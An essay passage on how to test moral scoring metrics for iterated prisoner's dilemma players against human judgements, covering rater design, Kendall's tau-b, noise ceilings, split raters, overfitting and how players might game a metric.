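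They also assumed that at least one of the definitions was a good description of people's judgement. But their method could return "none", and when they replaced demographic parity with other definitions, it couldn't confidently match most participants to any of them. A test of morality metrics should also be able to return "none", because all the existing metrics may be poor.

Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive, but also argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's own idea of it. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that this assumes people are good judges of fairness and share a single idea of it. Americans' long disagreement over affirmative action suggests that people don't share one. Cooper also asks who should get to decide, and suggests giving more weight to the communities that a decision affects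 most.

The objection doesn't affect the percentages in the table, but they can't show on their own that demographic parity is fair. Similarly, a high correlation between eigenmoses and people's ratings would show that eigenmoses describes those people's judgements well, but we would need a further argument to conclude that tit-for-tat really is better than always cooperate. Cooper recommends stating such moral assumptions openly, then changing them to see whether the conclusion still holds.

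### Showing people the games

A test of the IPD metrics would begin with a set of tournaments. These should be small, because nobody can take in 200 rounds against every opponent. In the earlier example with always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Grudger, cutting each match to five rounds doesn't change the ranking on any of Singer-Clark's four metrics. The six matches between different players then total only 30 rounds, which would fit on a page.

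Raters should have at least as much information as the metric uses. Eigenmoses depends on how every player treated every other. If a rater sees only tit-for-tat's match with always defect, we can't tell whether she disagrees with the metric or just lacks information it uses. She will also see the order of the moves, which eigenmoses doesn't use. It is fair to show her this, because the test is partly meant to find out whether such omissions matter.

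In these four-player tournaments, tit-for-tat and Grudger make exactly the same moves, so a rater could prefer one of them only if she knew their rules. Researchers therefore have to decide whether people will judge what a player did or what it was disposed to do. Singer-Clark's metrics use the record of play, so they are better suited to judgements of what a player did. Molnar and colleagues' scores use a player's probabilities of cooperating, which are closer to a disposition.

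Raters could see the games as bare histories, with neutral names for the moves and the points each player earned, or as stories, such as Ruth and Dan's quarrel about the cleaning. Bare histories keep out irrelevant details, but people may treat them as puzzles. Stories are more natural, but a rater may assume that Dan is ill or dislike him because he reminds her of an old flatmate. Researchers could present each case in both forms to different people and swap the names. If a metric predicts verdicts on the histories but not on the stories, it may describe only how people judge abstract games.

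### What to ask

Which metric best matches human judgement could depend on the question people are asked. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge players after one or two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Their data seem to be the closest anyone has collected to what such a test needs. Here are their findings for two-round games in which one player cooperated and the other defected in the first round.

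| First round | The player's next move | How people saw it |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperated and the other defected | Defects | Reasonable but not kind |
| The player defected and the other cooperated | Cooperates | Reasonable but not kind |
| The player defected and the other cooperated | Defects again | Not reasonable |

The cooperation rate would probably match people's ratings well if researchers asked how kind the players were, but a metric that excuses retaliation might match better if they asked how reasonable the players were. Grossmann and colleagues didn't ask how moral the players were, and they didn't compare the answers with any metric. Some raters may take "moral" to mean kind and others to mean something closer to reasonable, so it would be safer to use different words with different groups of raters and report all the results.

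There is some reason to expect a simple metric to do well even if the test uses the word "moral". *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that people see cooperators as more moral than defectors. In *Social game theory*, Krueger, Heck and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than a decade of their own research on how observers judge players in several games. They found that judgements of morality respond strongly to behaviour "and little else", while judgements of competence also depend on the outcome.

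This is hard to reconcile with the judgements of the Nottingham students, who condemned a free rider more if his partner had been generous. It also doesn't show what people think of retaliation in a repeated game. Defecting after a betrayal is part of a retaliator's behaviour, so people could respond only to behaviour and still treat this differently from an unprovoked defection.

Researchers must also choose between ratings and paired comparisons. With ratings, people can say that a player was neither good nor bad, or that everyone in a tournament behaved terribly. But one person's +20 may mean the same as another's +40. Paired comparisons avoid this problem by asking only which of two players behaved better, but they can't show whether people approved of either. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 with four players to 45 with ten. A sensible compromise would be to collect ratings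 of every player and comparisons for the most informative pairs.

### Choosing cases that separate the metrics

Comparing most pairs of strategies would tell us little about which metric best matches human judgement. In the example, all four of Singer-Clark's metrics rank always defect last, so asking people whether it behaved worse than tit-for-tat can't help us choose between them. The cooperation rate and eigenmoses rank only two of the six pairs in opposite orders: always cooperate and tit-for-tat, and always cooperate and Grudger.

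Other pairs would test other metrics. For example, comparing tit-for-tat with the Bully would test the reciprocity score of Molnar and colleagues against the cooperation rate. A researcher could test the problem of majorities by running a tournament with a group of five and a group of two, in which players cooperate with their own group and defect against the other. On the cooperation rate, a member of the majority gets 0.67 and a member of the minority 0.17. Eigenjesus and eigenmoses also give the majority higher scores. Only the good-partner rating gives both groups the same score, because in every match both players cooperate equally often. If people blamed both groups equally, the good-partner rating would match their judgement best, even though it had looked rather crude.

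A test consisting only of such cases would be misleading about how often a metric is right, much as an exam of only trick questions would underestimate a student. The test should therefore also include randomly chosen cases, with separate results for the two sets.

### A worked example

One way to compare a metric's ranking with people's is Kendall's tau-b. We look at every pair of players and count a pair as an agreement if both rankings put the same player higher, and as a disagreement if they put different players higher. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as neither. Then

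tau-b = (agreements − disagreements)/√(*P* × *Q*),

where *P* is the number of pairs that people did not tie and *Q* is the number that the metric did not tie. A value of 1 means that the rankings are the same, 0 that agreements and disagreements cancel out, and −1 that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

Suppose raters know the rules of our four players and rank them in the order always cooperate, tit-for-tat, Grudger, always defect. People might choose this order if they valued kindness most and preferred tit-for-tat to Grudger because it forgives. The cooperation rate gives tit-for-tat and Grudger the same score but otherwise matches the raters' order, so there are 5 agreements and no disagreements. The raters have no ties and the cooperation rate has one, so *P* is 6, *Q* is 5, and tau-b is 5/√30, or 0.91.

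On eigenmoses, always-cooperate scores below tit-for-tat and Grudger, so there are 3 agreements and 2 disagreements, and tau-b is only 1/√30, or 0.18. On eigenjesus, the three cooperative players tie, so there are 3 agreements and no disagreements, and tau-b is 3/√18, or 0.71.

Now suppose that people disapprove of Always Cooperate because it rewards a cheat, and rank it third, behind tit-for-tat and Grudger. The table compares the two hypothetical rankings, using the scores from the Axelrod library.

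| Metric | Tau-b if people put always cooperate first | Tau-b if people put it third |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Good-partner rating | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Eigenjesus | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Eigenmoses | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The best and worst metrics change places depending on how people rate a single strategy, always cooperate. If people rank it first, a count of cooperative moves predicts their judgements better than either eigenvector metric. Eigenjesus also does no better than a cruder rule that gives 1 to any player who ever cooperated and 0 to any player who never did. Researchers should always include simple baselines like these, because otherwise a correlation of 0.71 might look like support for the theory behind eigenjesus when it only reflects people's dislike of always defect.

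Four players are also far too few to test a metric. There are 12 ways to put one player first and another last while tying the remaining two, and against any ranking without ties, one of the 12 will get the top score, a tau-b of 0.91. A metric that produced one of the 12 at random would therefore get that score one time in twelve.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect metric would not correlate perfectly with people's ratings, because ratings are noisy. People get tired, misread the table or feel more generous at some times than at others. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with human ratings that any metric could reach, given how much raters disagree.

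To estimate it, we need the reliability of a single rater, which is the typical correlation between two people's ratings of the same players. Suppose this is 0.3. Averaging the ratings of *k* people cancels out some of the noise, and the standard formula for the reliability of the average is

0.3*k*/(1 + 0.3(*k* − 1)).

With 20 raters, the reliability is 6/6.7, or 0.90. The ceiling is the square root of this, about 0.95, because only the ratings contain noise when a metric is compared with them, whereas reliability compares two noisy sets of ratings.

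| Number of raters | Reliability of their average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The same result can therefore mean different things. If a metric's correlation with the average of 20 raters is 0.70, we can divide by 0.95 to estimate its correlation with the average opinion of a very large group, which gives 0.74. With only five raters, the same 0.70 would suggest a true correlation of 0.85. A researcher who didn't report the ceiling might reject a good metric because too few people had rated the players. (This calculation is for ordinary correlations between scores. The ceiling for Kendall's tau-b would be different.)

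### Raters who split into camps

The noise ceiling counts all disagreement between raters as noise. But two people may rate the strategy "always cooperate" differently because one admires its kindness and the other thinks it helps cheats. Recruiting more raters makes the average rating more stable but doesn't resolve this disagreement.

Suppose half the raters hold the first of our hypothetical rankings and half hold the second. The average ranks are then 1.5 for tit-for-tat, 2 for always cooperate, 2.5 for Grudger and 4 for always defect. No rater holds the resulting order, which puts always cooperate between tit-for-tat and Grudger. Against this average ranking, the cooperation rate and eigenmoses both get a tau-b of 0.55, though each fits half of the raters almost perfectly. Eigenjesus scores highest, at 0.71, because it gives the three cooperative players the same score and so does not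 order the players the raters disagree about.

To avoid this mistake, researchers could compare each metric with each person's own ratings before averaging. They could also use half of a person's ratings to assign them to a camp, then test the camp's metric on the other half. Sorting people by religion or politics would probably work less well. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies moral intuitions online, asked Americans how immoral various actions were. Impurity predicted Christians' judgements better than other people's, but the correlation between being Christian and relying on impurity was only 0.26. Liberals and conservatives barely differed in the study of fairness formulas, where 80% and 74% respectively followed demographic parity for crime.

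If there are two large camps, no single ranking can describe both. We would need a metric for each, and anyone who wanted one official score would have to choose between them on moral grounds, as Goldstein's Plato said.

### New players, new raters

A metric can also fit one set of ratings by luck. Its designer can adjust many details, such as where eigenmoses has its zero or which opponents to include in a reactive mean. Suppose 20 metrics each rank our four players at random, with two players tied. The chance that at least one metric gets the top tau-b of 0.91 is 1 − (11/12)²⁰, or about 82%. If the researcher reported only the best-scoring metric, its fit would look impressive.

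The metric should be adjusted on one set of tournaments and then tested on others with its formula unchanged. Testing it with new raters alone isn't enough, because a formula fitted to the quirks of ten strategies would seem to work just as well when new people judged the same ten. The new tournaments should contain different strategies in different proportions, especially if the metric's scores depend on who else is playing. They should include players who make mistakes, reform after a bad start or belong to a persecuted minority.

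Aaronson believes that a metric that accounts for who started defecting and who forgave could more or less match our intuitions about IPD players, at least if the players could learn how others had behaved. A test against human judgement could check this claim. He limits a similar claim to cases where intuition is clear. This restriction is fair if researchers use the raters' agreement to identify the clear cases before computing the scores. If they did so afterwards, they could dismiss every failure as an unclear case.

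The test should also vary the wording and the country, since both seemed to matter in the one-off games. Translation may be difficult because another language may not distinguish between "kind", "reasonable" and "moral" in the same way. It is somewhat reassuring that Grossmann and colleagues found a related distinction in both Pakistan and North America, where people expected a reasonable person to give away more money than a rational one. The Pakistani participants included bankers, street merchants and villagers who mostly barter. The difference was weaker among the bankers, so even one country may need more than one group of raters.

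### When players aim at the score

A metric that passes all these tests could still fail once players try to score well on it. Aaronson describes how this happened to web search. Google's method worked because people already had their own reasons for linking to pages, so the links contained information about what they found useful. Once a high rank became valuable, an industry grew up to manipulate it. Aaronson argues that the links still contain information because people also make them for reasons other than raising a page's rank.

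Players in an ordinary tournament are trying to win points, so their moves show how they treat others when kindness means giving up points. If they are trying to get a high moral score instead, they can look for gaps in the formula. For example, the reciprocity score ignores the opening move. A player that defected in the first round against always cooperate, then copied its partner, would earn 5 points in that round instead of 3, lose nothing later and still have perfect reciprocity. Raters who saw the match would probably notice the unprovoked betrayal.

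Researchers could test whether the metric can be gamed by asking people to design players that score as highly as possible on it, or by training programs to do so, and then having new raters judge those players. If the scores go up but the ratings don't, the metric would make a poor basis for a prize or training reward, though it may still describe players who aren't trying to maximize it. The norm-followers that Tennant and colleagues trained would have been a good case to show raters, because they kept their penalties low partly by avoiding cooperators.
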